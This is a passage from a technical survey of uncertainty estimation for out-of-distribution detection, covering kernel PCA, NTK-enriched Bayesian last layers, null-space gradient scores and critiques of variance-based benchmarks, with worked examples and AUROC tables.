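We can compare it with the predictive variance by leaving out the centring and splitting φ(x) into components c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ, where Φ is the matrix of training features. Each squared score is then a weighted sum of the cⱼ². The weight on cⱼ² depends on the eigenvalue λⱼ, which measures how strongly the training inputs cover direction j. The table shows the weights for three directions, with σ² = 1 for the predictive variance and q = 2 for kernel PCA.

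| Score | Weight on cⱼ² | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance to the full span | 1 if λⱼ = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive variance | σ²/(λⱼ + σ²) | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Kernel PCA | 0 for the leading q, otherwise 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Limit of variance/σ² without noise | 1/λⱼ | 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |

Distance to the full span can't distinguish inputs here because the training inputs cover all three directions, however weakly. This is another case of variance starvation, which is hard to avoid with large datasets. ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs, has 1,281,167 training images, enough to span the feature space for any practical number of random features. Dropping the weak directions makes the distance useful again. In effect, kernel PCA replaces the noise term's gradual weighting with a sharp cutoff.

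With the cutoff, ordinary inputs also leave a remainder, and the user has to choose q. An input that is unusual only in how far it lies along a leading direction leaves no remainder, so the score misses it. This is a serious problem for PCA on raw features, whose vectors can be arbitrarily long. Random Fourier feature vectors all have a length close to 1, so an input with little of its length in the leading directions must leave a large remainder.

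#### Choosing the kernel

The choice of kernel matters a great deal. Fang and colleagues found that PCA on the raw features separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs poorly, and that a Gaussian kernel on unscaled features does very badly. Separation improved when they first scaled the feature vectors to length 1. They took this step from a nearest-neighbour detector whose performance drops markedly without it.

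Their 2025 extension attributes the improvement to centring. Familiar and unfamiliar images produce features of different lengths, so their means differ, and subtracting the training mean misplaces the unfamiliar features. This explanation seems incomplete, since a difference in means should itself help to tell the groups apart. Length may matter more directly, because in PCA on raw features, a short vector can leave only a short remainder after projection if the mean is near zero. Unfamiliar images with short feature vectors would then look familiar, just as dark images do under the ReLU kernel.

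The evidence for the kernel includes plots of CIFAR-10 features alongside features of scene photographs from two other datasets. Different kinds of unfamiliar images may differ from the training set in other ways.

#### Two formulas that omit the distance to the span

The 2025 version also offers Nyström features, whose landmarks are the training images with the lowest values of a confidence score computed from the class scores. Fang and colleagues reason that these images lie near the edge of the familiar region, which uniform sampling covers poorly. But their reconstruction error omits the Nyström residual, so the score of an image unlike every landmark stays close to a fixed value, however unusual the image is. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 limits this problem because no two vectors are then more than 2 apart, so the kernel exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²) never falls below exp(−4γ).

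Their formula for the exact kernel has a related problem. It gives the score as ‖U_pᵀk(x)‖, where the columns of U_p are the eigenvectors of K with the p smallest eigenvalues. The squared remainder in the embedding space, again without centring, is instead

v(x) + Σ (uⱼᵀk(x))²/λⱼ

with the sum over those p eigenvectors. The formula leaves out both the division by λⱼ and v(x), the squared distance to the span. With training inputs 0 and 2, the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and p = 1, it gives 0.61 at the training input 2 and practically 0 at the distant input 10. The correct lengths are 0.66 and 1. Close agreement with this formula is therefore weak evidence that an approximation measures distance well.

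#### Tests and cost

Fang and colleagues tested the detector mainly on ImageNet-1K, with features from ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. The OOD sets contained plants and animals, two kinds of scenes, and textures. They claim state-of-the-art results by AUROC and by the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, but both are averages over the OOD sets and can hide a failure on one set.

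The saving in computation over nearest neighbours is easier to check. With ResNet-50 features, comparing one image with all ImageNet training images takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, while kernel PCA with 4,000 random features and q = 1,000 takes about 12 million. Fang and colleagues describe the amount of computation as proportional to the number of random features, but this leaves out the projection, which accounts for a third of kernel PCA's multiplications in this example.

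### Bayesian last layers with NTK features

A Bayesian last layer treats the output weights of a trained network as uncertain and everything before them as fixed. Let φ(x) now be the last-layer features with a constant 1 appended for the bias, and Φ the table of these vectors for the training inputs. With a standard Gaussian prior on the output weights, the posterior variance is

v_last(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I)⁻¹φ(x)

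This is the random-feature formula with learned features in place of random ones. Its weakness is that it ignores uncertainty in the weights of earlier layers. The neural tangent kernel includes those weights by using the gradient of the output with respect to every weight, but in a large network that gradient may have hundreds of millions of entries.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues approximate the missing part from the last-layer features. Their method has four steps:

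1. For a sample of training inputs, compute ψ(x), the gradient with respect to all the earlier weights at their trained values.
2. Use least squares to find the matrix A for which Aφ(x) best matches ψ(x).
3. Form C = I + AᵀA, which has only as many rows and columns as there are last-layer features.
4. For a test input, replace I in the formula above by C⁻¹.

The new variance is

v_rich(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + C⁻¹)⁻¹φ(x)

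This is the variance of a Bayesian last layer whose output weights have prior covariance C instead of I.

#### Why the variance cannot fall

At every input x, v_rich(x) is at least v_last(x). For any vector z, zᵀCz = |z|² + |Az|² ≥ |z|², so every eigenvalue of C is at least 1 and every eigenvalue of C⁻¹ is at most 1. If M is the matrix in brackets, replacing I by C⁻¹ therefore does not increase zᵀMz for any z. Inverting two positive definite matrices reverses their order in this sense, so the variance cannot fall.

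The variance increases most along feature directions that the training data cover least. Suppose that along one feature direction C equals 4 and ΦᵀΦ/σ² equals 10. For a test feature of length 1 in that direction, the variance rises by about 7%, from 1/11 to 1/10.25. If the training data don't cover the direction at all, it rises from 1 to 4. This pattern should help detection when unfamiliar inputs lie along poorly covered directions. The theorem doesn't guarantee a better ranking, because it allows the variance to rise at familiar inputs too.

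The method also can't undo feature collapse. In the shape-and-colour example, the gradient with respect to the earlier weights u₁ and u₂ is (x₁, x₂) at any input with x₁ > 0. For the training inputs it is (1, 0) and (2, 0), so A maps the feature h to (h, 0). At the test input (2, 5) the true gradient is (2, 5), but the method never computes it. It uses (2, 0) instead, which lacks the second component that would reveal the new colour, so the variance equals that of the training input (2, 0).

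#### Subsampling and measured results

To save computation, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate both A and ΦᵀΦ from a random subset of the training inputs. Their error bound doesn't grow with the size of the full training set, and they argue that the subset needs only about as many inputs as there are features. But their theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of the average feature product to be large relative to the longest feature vector, and that ratio is at most 1 divided by the number of features. With 512 features and 95% confidence, the subset would need at least 475 million inputs to meet this condition, so the support for subsampling comes from experiments.

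In a regression experiment on wine data, red wines were the training data and white wines were the OOD data. The AUROC was 0.96 for the enriched last layer, with or without subsampling, and 0.88 for the standard one. The results below are for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The score is the variance of the predicted class's raw output, and the ± values are standard errors.

| Method | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
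|---|---|---|
| Standard Bayesian last layer | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.02 |
| Enriched last layer, subsampled | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Dropout | 0.92 ± 0.001 | 0.61 ± 0.02 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.80 ± 0.20 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |

The gain of 0.03 over the standard last layer is small, less than 1.5 standard errors of the difference on each OOD set. Dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the predictions vary, did slightly better on SVHN. But dropout requires its own training procedure, and the network trained that way also fitted ordinary test images much better, so dropout's lead may not come from the uncertainty score.

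A larger difference appeared in a decision problem where exploration helps. In the hardest version, the best action yields its reward only in a small region that the program must discover. Relative to random choice, regret was 55.8 with the standard last layer and 21.8 with the enriched one. In this problem the size of the variance matters as well as its ranking, because the size determines how often the program tries uncertain actions.

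### Changing weights without changing training predictions

The full gradients retain information that the last layer discards. A trained network's weights can usually move in many directions without changing any training prediction. If a test prediction changes a lot along those directions, the training data do not determine it.

Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to the weights, taken at their trained values, and let G be the matrix whose rows are the gradients at the training inputs. A small weight change Δ changes the prediction at x by about g(x)·Δ, so the training predictions stay about the same if GΔ = 0. The set of all such Δ is the null space of G. It is also called the kernel of G, which is unrelated to kernels as similarity functions.

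To sample a plausible network, draw a vector of independent Gaussians with variance 1, project it onto the null space and add the result to the trained weights. If the training gradients are linearly independent, the matrix P = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹G projects onto their span, and I − P projects onto the null space. The variance of the prediction at x, in the linear approximation, is

g(x)ᵀ(I − P)(I − P)ᵀg(x) = ‖g(x) − Pg(x)‖²

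This equals the squared distance from the test gradient to the span of the training gradients. Since GGᵀ contains the inner products of the training gradients, the squared distance is also the noise-free posterior variance under the neural tangent kernel, with the kernel computed at the trained weights instead of the initial ones. With several outputs, the span includes the gradients of every output at every training input, and the score is the sum of the squared distances from the gradients of the test input's outputs to that span. The result assumes the same prior variance for every weight.

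In the shape-and-colour example, the gradient with respect to (u₁, u₂, v) is (x₁, x₂, x₁) when v = 1, u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and x₁ > 0. The training gradients are (1, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 2). The test gradient (2, 5, 2) lies at a squared distance of 25 from their span, because the null space includes changes to u₂, the weight on colour. The score therefore depends on colour even though the feature h does not. More generally, the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights contains the raw input multiplied by signals from the later layers, so it carries no information about the input if those signals are zero.

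#### From the full span to a sketch

Using the full span of the training gradients can also make the variance zero everywhere here. With 50,000 training images and ten classes, there can be up to 500,000 gradients, enough to span the whole weight space of a network with 200,000 weights and leave no null space. Practical versions therefore keep only the leading directions, as kernel PCA does. This works because a few eigenvalues of GᵀG are usually much larger than the rest, but the resulting score also includes weight changes that affect training predictions.

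Miani, Beretta and Hauberg proposed such a version in 2024, the sketched Lanczos uncertainty score. The Lanczos algorithm finds leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying by GᵀG, without storing that matrix. But for a network with 200 million weights, even 100 eigenvectors take 80 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so the method compresses each one with a fixed random projection as soon as it is computed. It then makes the compressed vectors perpendicular to one another. For a test input, it compresses the gradient in the same way and subtracts the squared length of its projection onto those vectors from |g(x)|². The compression error is proportional to |g(x)|², so it matters most for familiar inputs, whose true distance is a small difference between two large numbers.

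The table compares the AUROC of the 2024 method with that of a deep ensemble. The 2024 method and its competitors could each store at most as many numbers as three copies of the network contain.

| Training set | Weights in the network | OOD set | Sketched score | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15,000 | FashionMNIST | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 15,000 | K-MNIST | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| FashionMNIST | 40,000 | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.92 |
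| CIFAR-10 | 200,000 | SVHN | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200,000 | CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On CIFAR-10 the sketched score beat the ensemble, and also a method that used the same memory to store uncompressed eigenvectors (0.67 on SVHN). With the small MNIST network, the score rated pictures of clothes as more familiar than digits, but it did well on the reverse task, with FashionMNIST as the training set. For a network with 4 million weights trained on celebrity faces, the AUROC against pictures of food was 0.95. For a transformer with 200 million weights, trained on ImageNet without certain classes, the AUROC against the omitted classes ranged from 0.37 for odometers to 0.83 for volcanoes. So access to every layer's gradients doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar images lie far from the span.

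### Cost and dependence on the network

Only SNGP requires training the classifier in a special way. The other methods work on an already trained network, although they need access to its training data. The table compares the main resources they need beyond those for an ordinary prediction.

| Method | Extra work before use | Stored for the score | Extra work per test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP | Training with the constraint | A square matrix, one row per random feature | Random features and one matrix product |
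| Kernel PCA | One pass over the training features and an eigendecomposition | q directions and the random frequencies | Random features and a projection |
| Enriched last layer | Gradients for a subset of training inputs | A square matrix, one row per last-layer feature | One matrix product |
| Sketched null-space score | One pass over the training data per retained direction | Compressed directions and the random projection | A full gradient for each output |

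The null-space score needs a gradient for each output, which takes a lot of computation for networks with many classes. A thousand ImageNet classes would require a thousand gradients per image, unless the user samples outputs or uses a randomized estimate of the sum. The other methods in the table need only a forward pass and some small matrix products.

The gradient score is the only one of the four that uses every layer of an ordinary trained network. Kernel PCA and the enriched last layer cannot recover information that the last hidden layer has lost. Ray's detector needs less computation than the gradient score and combines the last layer's features with 128 from an earlier layer, which retain more information about texture. SNGP changes the features themselves but may preserve pixel differences that are irrelevant to whether an input is familiar.

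The network and the experimental setup can matter more than the choice of score. For deep ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the AUROC ranged from 0.46 in the sketched-score comparison to 0.80, a very uncertain estimate, in the tests by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues. These experiments used different networks and somewhat different measures of disagreement. A gain of 0.03 on one network is therefore weak evidence that the methods would rank the same way on another.

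## What a high or low variance says about an input

A high variance means that functions which fit the training data still give different outputs at the test input. Using variance to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs assumes that these functions agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. They usually agree on familiar inputs, because they all have to fit the data. D'Angelo and Henning question whether they disagree elsewhere. Conditioning on data doesn't create disagreement away from the data, so any disagreement there must come from the prior, the distribution over functions before training.

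### Two candidate functions

In an example from Henning and colleagues, only two functions are possible, g and h, and they differ at every input. The training outputs come from g. Once the data rule out h, no uncertainty remains at any input, however far it is from the training data.

Suppose the function is either g(x) = x or h(x) = x + 1, each with probability ½. The variance before training is then 0.25 everywhere. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, five observations of g typically make it about 22,000 times as likely as h. The variance then falls to about 0.00005, whether x is 0 or a million.

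More generally, if h has probability p given the data and g has probability 1 − p, the variance at x is p(1 − p)(g(x) − h(x))². The data affect only p, which is the same for all inputs. The ranking of inputs by variance is therefore fixed before training, and moving the training inputs would not change it.

Subtracting the average of g and h leaves a random function that is either d(x)/2 or −d(x)/2, where d = g − h. Its kernel is d(x)d(x′)/4, so the embedding of x is the single number d(x)/2. One training input spans this one-dimensional space, just as two inputs span the space for random straight lines.

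Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, and with enough hidden units they can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. D'Angelo and Henning doubt that this flexibility is enough for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, because the variance also depends on how much probability the prior gives to each function. The earlier comparison of narrow and wide Gaussian kernels supports their argument. Both kernels can approximate any continuous function on an interval, but after the same two exact observations, the variance at input 3 was almost 100 times as large with the narrow kernel as with the wide one.

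### Exact variance on digits and clothes

D'Angelo and Henning tested exact variances on SplitMNIST, which divides the MNIST digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). They treated each task as regression with labels −1 and 1 so that they could compute the posterior exactly, and trained on 1,000 images per task. The OOD images were either the other eight digits or clothes from FashionMNIST.

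For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the test digit with the highest variance had a much higher variance than the FashionMNIST image with the lowest. The variance therefore doesn't separate the two sets perfectly, but comparing only the most extreme image from each set doesn't show how often the variance fails.

The AUROC does show this. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

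| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Gaussian, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error function, one hidden layer | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |
| Cosine, weight variance 1 | 98.88% | 0.880 | 0.993 |
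| Cosine, weight variance 100 | 98.99% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

Each task has about 2,000 test digits and FashionMNIST has 10,000 test images, so there are about 20 million pairs of a digit and a FashionMNIST image. The ReLU kernel's AUROC of 0.995 means that the digit has the higher variance in about 100,000 of these pairs, so a striking counterexample is easy to find even for a good detector.

These results are hard to reconcile with the experiments in the plane. The ReLU kernel did badly on two clusters of points, where the Gaussian kernel did well, but on FashionMNIST it did slightly better than the Gaussian kernel at any of the three length scales. Its high AUROC may partly reflect a difference in brightness between the two datasets. Clothes fill more of a picture than pen strokes do, so FashionMNIST images tend to have larger norms, and the ReLU kernel gives larger variances to inputs with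 larger norms. One way to check would be to train on clothes and test on digits.

Brightness should help less with the other digits. On these, every kernel except the narrowest Gaussian had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90. The standard deviation between tasks was about 0.06, much larger than the differences between these kernels, so the results don't favour any of them.

D'Angelo and Henning found no length scale for the Gaussian kernel that avoids all mistakes, because some OOD images are closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits are.

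One experiment measured the variance across the plane through one test image and its two nearest training images, where every point is a weighted combination of the three. For the ReLU kernel, the point of lowest variance was not necessarily a training image, and it barely looked like a digit. This is a more serious problem than a few misranked test images, because the kernel can give very low variance to inputs that no benchmark includes.

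### Confidence under shift

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) report more favourable evidence in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*. They trained Gaussian process classifiers with the kernels of infinitely wide networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. A softmax turned the random functions into class probabilities. This made the exact posterior intractable, so they sampled from it with a Markov chain. They compared each Gaussian process with a trained finite network of the same architecture.

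Their main measure was calibration error, the gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy, averaged over groups of images with similar confidence. The table shows the results for convolutional networks, which process neighbouring pixels together. The foggy images are CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog at the highest of five levels.

| Test images | Measure | Finite network | Gaussian process |
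|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.576 | 0.609 |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Foggy CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 0.287 | 0.289 |
| Foggy CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| SVHN | Average confidence | 0.718 | 0.463 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average confidence | 0.812 | 0.474 |

The Gaussian process was much better calibrated, even in heavy fog. The finite network used the same main settings as the Gaussian process, which could have put the network at a disadvantage. When Adlam and colleagues tuned all of the network's settings separately, its accuracy rose to 0.632, but its calibration error was still 0.265. They concluded that networks are overconfident partly because of how they are usually trained, and that the prior is not the main cause.

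The Gaussian process's lower confidence on house numbers (SVHN) doesn't by itself mean better detection, because it was also less confident on CIFAR-10. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so we can use the table to estimate how far each model's confidence fell from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. The Gaussian process's average confidence on CIFAR-10 was between 0.578 and 0.640, and it fell by 0.115 to 0.177 on SVHN. The finite network's was at most 0.859 on CIFAR-10, so it fell by at most 0.141, and the two drops could be equal.

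The comparison on CIFAR-100 is more favourable to the Gaussian process, whose confidence fell by at least 0.104, while the finite network's fell by at most 0.047. These figures are averages, so they don't show how much the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, and we can't calculate an AUROC from them.

Confidence also differs from variance, but a second experiment by Adlam and colleagues connects the two more directly. They treated classification as regression, with one output per class, and defined the confidence in a class as the probability that its output is the largest in a draw from the posterior. Under this definition, high variance lowers confidence even when the means stay the same. For example, if two classes have outputs with means 0.8 and 0.2, raising the variance of both outputs from 0.05 to 0.5 lowers the confidence in the first class from 97% to 73%.

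They tested this version on CIFAR-10 images with many kinds of corruption. The convolutional kernel was the most accurate, with a median accuracy of 66%, compared with 56% for the fully connected network's kernel and 57% for an ordinary Gaussian kernel. The median calibration errors were closer, at 0.046 for the convolutional kernel, 0.039 for the fully connected one and 0.052 for the Gaussian, so the good calibration doesn't seem to depend much on using a network's kernel. When they applied the same method to features from a pretrained network, a Gaussian kernel again did nearly as well.

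### A model that can extrapolate

Prior knowledge can improve predictions and lower the variance far from the data at the same time. D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with 35 noisy observations of sin(x), at inputs spread between 0 and 12.5. They compared the Gaussian kernel with a periodic kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p)/ℓ²)

where p is the period and ℓ controls how quickly the function can vary within a period. Two inputs that are a whole number of periods apart have the same embedding, so they always have the same variance. With p = 2π, ℓ = 1 and a single exact observation at 0, the variance is 0.98 at π but 0 at 2π and at 200π.

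The training range covers almost exactly two periods, so every input on the line has a counterpart inside it. The periodic model's variance is therefore as low far from the data as near it, so it can't be used to detect inputs outside the range. The Gaussian kernel's variance rises outside the range as usual.

The periodic kernel predicted better on held-out inputs, with a mean squared error of 0.014 ± 0.008, against 0.029 ± 0.016 for the Gaussian kernel. These ranges overlap, so the difference is weak evidence on its own. The marginal likelihood is clearer evidence, since it was nearly 60 times higher for the periodic kernel (a difference of about 4.1 in its logarithm).

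D'Angelo and Henning take this as a sign of a more general conflict between accuracy and OOD detection. They cite a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on a model's expected error that depends on its training error and on how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the prior is restricted to suitable functions, the posterior needs to move less, which tightens the bound. But high variance away from the data requires a prior that allows many different functions there. However, the bound covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it gives no reason to restrict the functions outside the training range, except that most kernels apply the same assumptions everywhere.

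Accuracy and out-of-distribution detection don't always conflict. On SplitMNIST, increasing the Gaussian kernel's length scale from 1 to 10 raised the AUROC for detecting FashionMNIST inputs from 0.893 to 0.990, while accuracy stayed about the same.

#### When low variance far away is correct

If the function is periodic and the period is known, the periodic model's low variance is justified, because the model can predict accurately at x = 1,000 even though that input is far from every training input. Raising the variance there would make the model better at detecting OOD inputs but worse at describing what the data determine. People who want predictions to carry over to new conditions often build such knowledge into their models.

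The low variance is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Suppose we fix the period at 6.30 instead of 2π (about 6.283). Within the training range, the prediction error this causes is at most about 0.03, too small to notice among noisy measurements. But the phase error grows with distance, and near x = 1,180 the predicted wave is upside down. The variance there is still as low as in the training range, because the model includes no uncertainty about the period.

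One remedy is to treat the period as uncertain too. If its standard deviation is 0.02, the uncertainty in phase is only about 0.04 radians at the edge of the training range but over 3 radians at x = 1,000. The plausible waves then nearly coincide near the data, while far away their phases spread over the whole cycle, so the variance rises where extrapolation becomes unreliable. This works only for the assumptions we treat as uncertain. If the true wave stops at x = 500, a model in which it continues forever will still have too little variance beyond that point.

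### What OOD benchmarks test

If low variance far from the training data can be correct, a low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty is poor. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) therefore rejects OOD detection as a test of its method. It argues that epistemic uncertainty depends on which parameter settings remain plausible, not on distance from the training data alone. For example, a linear classifier cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from its decision boundary, however far the input is from the training data.

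The example depends on which output's variance we measure. Grünefeld and colleagues use the variance of the predicted probability. Suppose that at distance c in some direction, the classifier's raw score has mean 4c and standard deviation c. Only about one plausible classifier in 32,000 puts such an input on the other side of the boundary. As c grows, the variance of the probability approaches 0.00003, while the variance of the raw score, c², grows without limit. A detector that used the variance of the raw score would flag the distant input even though nearly all plausible classifiers agree on its class.

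A low mean probability also limits the variance for rare classes. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that a probability with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). If the average predicted probability of a disease is 0.01, its variance can't exceed 0.0099, even when the plausible models disagree as much as possible. Toure and Stephens therefore divide each class's variance by 2μ, which makes rare and common classes easier to compare.

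D'Angelo and Henning also object that researchers often test new approximations to the Bayesian posterior on OOD detection, as if the exact posterior were sure to do well. If nobody knows how well the exact posterior would do, a high AUROC is not evidence of a good approximation. In the example with two functions, an approximation that wrongly added variance far from the data would detect distant inputs better than the exact posterior does.

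A more direct test compares the approximation with the posterior. Grünefeld and colleagues do this on small problems, where they can draw reliable samples from the posterior. Their score is the squared length of the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the weights. This corresponds to the first term of the squared-distance formula, without subtracting the part that the training inputs determine. The score can be computed without training data, which is useful for large language models, but it reflects the location of the training inputs only through the trained weights. Its rank correlation with the sampled variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 on classification problems.

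Some users, however, need OOD detection itself. A hospital that wants to stop a classifier from labelling the wrong kind of scan has little use for a perfect posterior that doesn't help detect such scans. An OOD benchmark is a fair test for this purpose, provided its OOD inputs resemble those the hospital will receive. Toure and Stephens use benchmarks in this limited way, comparing scores computed from the same posterior samples on particular datasets. They say explicitly that they don't claim the scores are reliable OOD detectors in general.

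Their results also show why ranking has to be tested directly. They trained a network to predict death among intensive-care patients and used newborns as the OOD group. The sum of the class variances was on average 1.71 times as high for newborns as for ordinary patients, the largest ratio of any score they tried. But its AUROC was 0.778, lower than the 0.815 of the rescaled version, whose ratio was 1.62. A few very high values can raise the average a lot even when most of the two groups' scores overlap.

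### Sampling inputs of low variance

A benchmark covers only the OOD inputs that someone thought to include. D'Angelo and Henning propose working in the opposite direction, by generating inputs with low variance and checking whether they look like the training data. If σ(x) is the posterior standard deviation, they draw inputs with probability proportional to

exp(−σ(x)/T)

where the temperature T controls how strongly the sampling favours low variance. A user can inspect the samples or measure how much they differ from the training inputs, for instance with the maximum mean discrepancy. Samples that look nothing like the training data reveal inputs that the detector would wrongly accept.

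They tried this on a one-dimensional regression problem, using an infinitely wide cosine network and T = 1. They first fitted the model to the left half of the data, sampled low-variance inputs and labelled them with the model's own predictions. They then fitted a model to the right half together with these artificial examples. The result looked similar to a model fitted to all the real data, so the samples replaced the left half reasonably well.

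Temperature matters more than this example suggests. Suppose the prior variance is 1, and the training data reduce σ to nearly 0 in one tenth of an interval and leave it at 1 elsewhere. With T = 1, an input outside that tenth is still 37% as likely to be sampled as one inside it, and only 23% of the samples come from inside. With T = 0.1, more than 99.9% do. D'Angelo and Henning also mention sampling in proportion to 1 − σ(x)², which excludes inputs whose variance the data haven't reduced. Excluding them matters for images, because nearly all possible pixel grids are unlike any photograph, and they would dominate the samples even if each had only a small probability.

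On SplitMNIST, neither the ReLU kernel's variance nor the Gaussian kernel's is suited to generating digits. The inputs with the lowest variance under the ReLU kernel barely resemble digits. Under the Gaussian kernel, variance is low only in balls around the training images, and these balls can contain OOD images and leave out ordinary test digits.

Sampling also can't reveal false alarms. A Gaussian kernel with a very short length scale has low variance only at near-copies of the training inputs. Its samples would look like real digits, but the detector would flag almost every new digit. Testing the variance on held-out ordinary inputs would expose this.

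### Rare, undetermined or wrong

Much of the disagreement about variance comes from treating three questions as one: whether the input is rare among the training inputs, whether the training data leave the function undetermined at that input, and whether the prediction is wrong. The table shows that the answers can differ.

| Case | Is the input rare? | Is the variance high? | Is the prediction wrong? |
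|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic kernel with the right period, x = 1,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Periodic kernel with period 6.30, x near 1,180 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gaussian kernel, true function zero everywhere, distant input | Yes | Yes | No |
| A digit that could equally be a 4 or a 9, with plenty of similar training examples | No | No | About half the time |

Variance directly measures only how uncertain we are about the function's value at an input, under the kernel's assumptions. To use it as a measure of how rare the input is, we need a kernel that lets the function's values in unfamiliar regions vary independently of its values at the training data, as the Gaussian kernel does far from the data.

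Using the variance to predict errors requires different assumptions. If the kernel and the noise level are right, the expected squared error when predicting a new measurement at x is v_σ(x) + σ². The ambiguous digit has a low v_σ(x), but its label is unpredictable, which corresponds to a large σ². The upside-down wave has a large error because the kernel is wrong, and neither term accounts for error from a wrong kernel.

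Grünefeld and colleagues tested how well uncertainty predicts errors in four language models. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, their epistemic score separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Asking the models to judge their own answers gave 0.69. The researchers suggest that a model can be equally confident in true and false claims. Their score only roughly approximates the posterior variance, so a closer approximation might do somewhat better. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the epistemic score reached 0.55, the same as the models' judgement of their own answers. Combining the score with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty raised it to 0.63.

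The best score for avoiding harmful errors may also differ from the best one for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Toure and Stephens trained a classifier to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs and passed the 20% of images with the highest scores to a doctor. Among the remaining patients who needed treatment, the classifier classified 30% as safe when the score used only the disease grades that require treatment, and 34% when the score was a standard measure of uncertainty over all grades. In the intensive-care experiment, using only the death class's contribution to the score, rather than both classes' contributions, lowered the AUROC for detecting newborns from 0.815 to 0.740. The survival class's contribution was 2.15 times as high for newborns as for ordinary patients, while the death class's was only 1.30 times as high.
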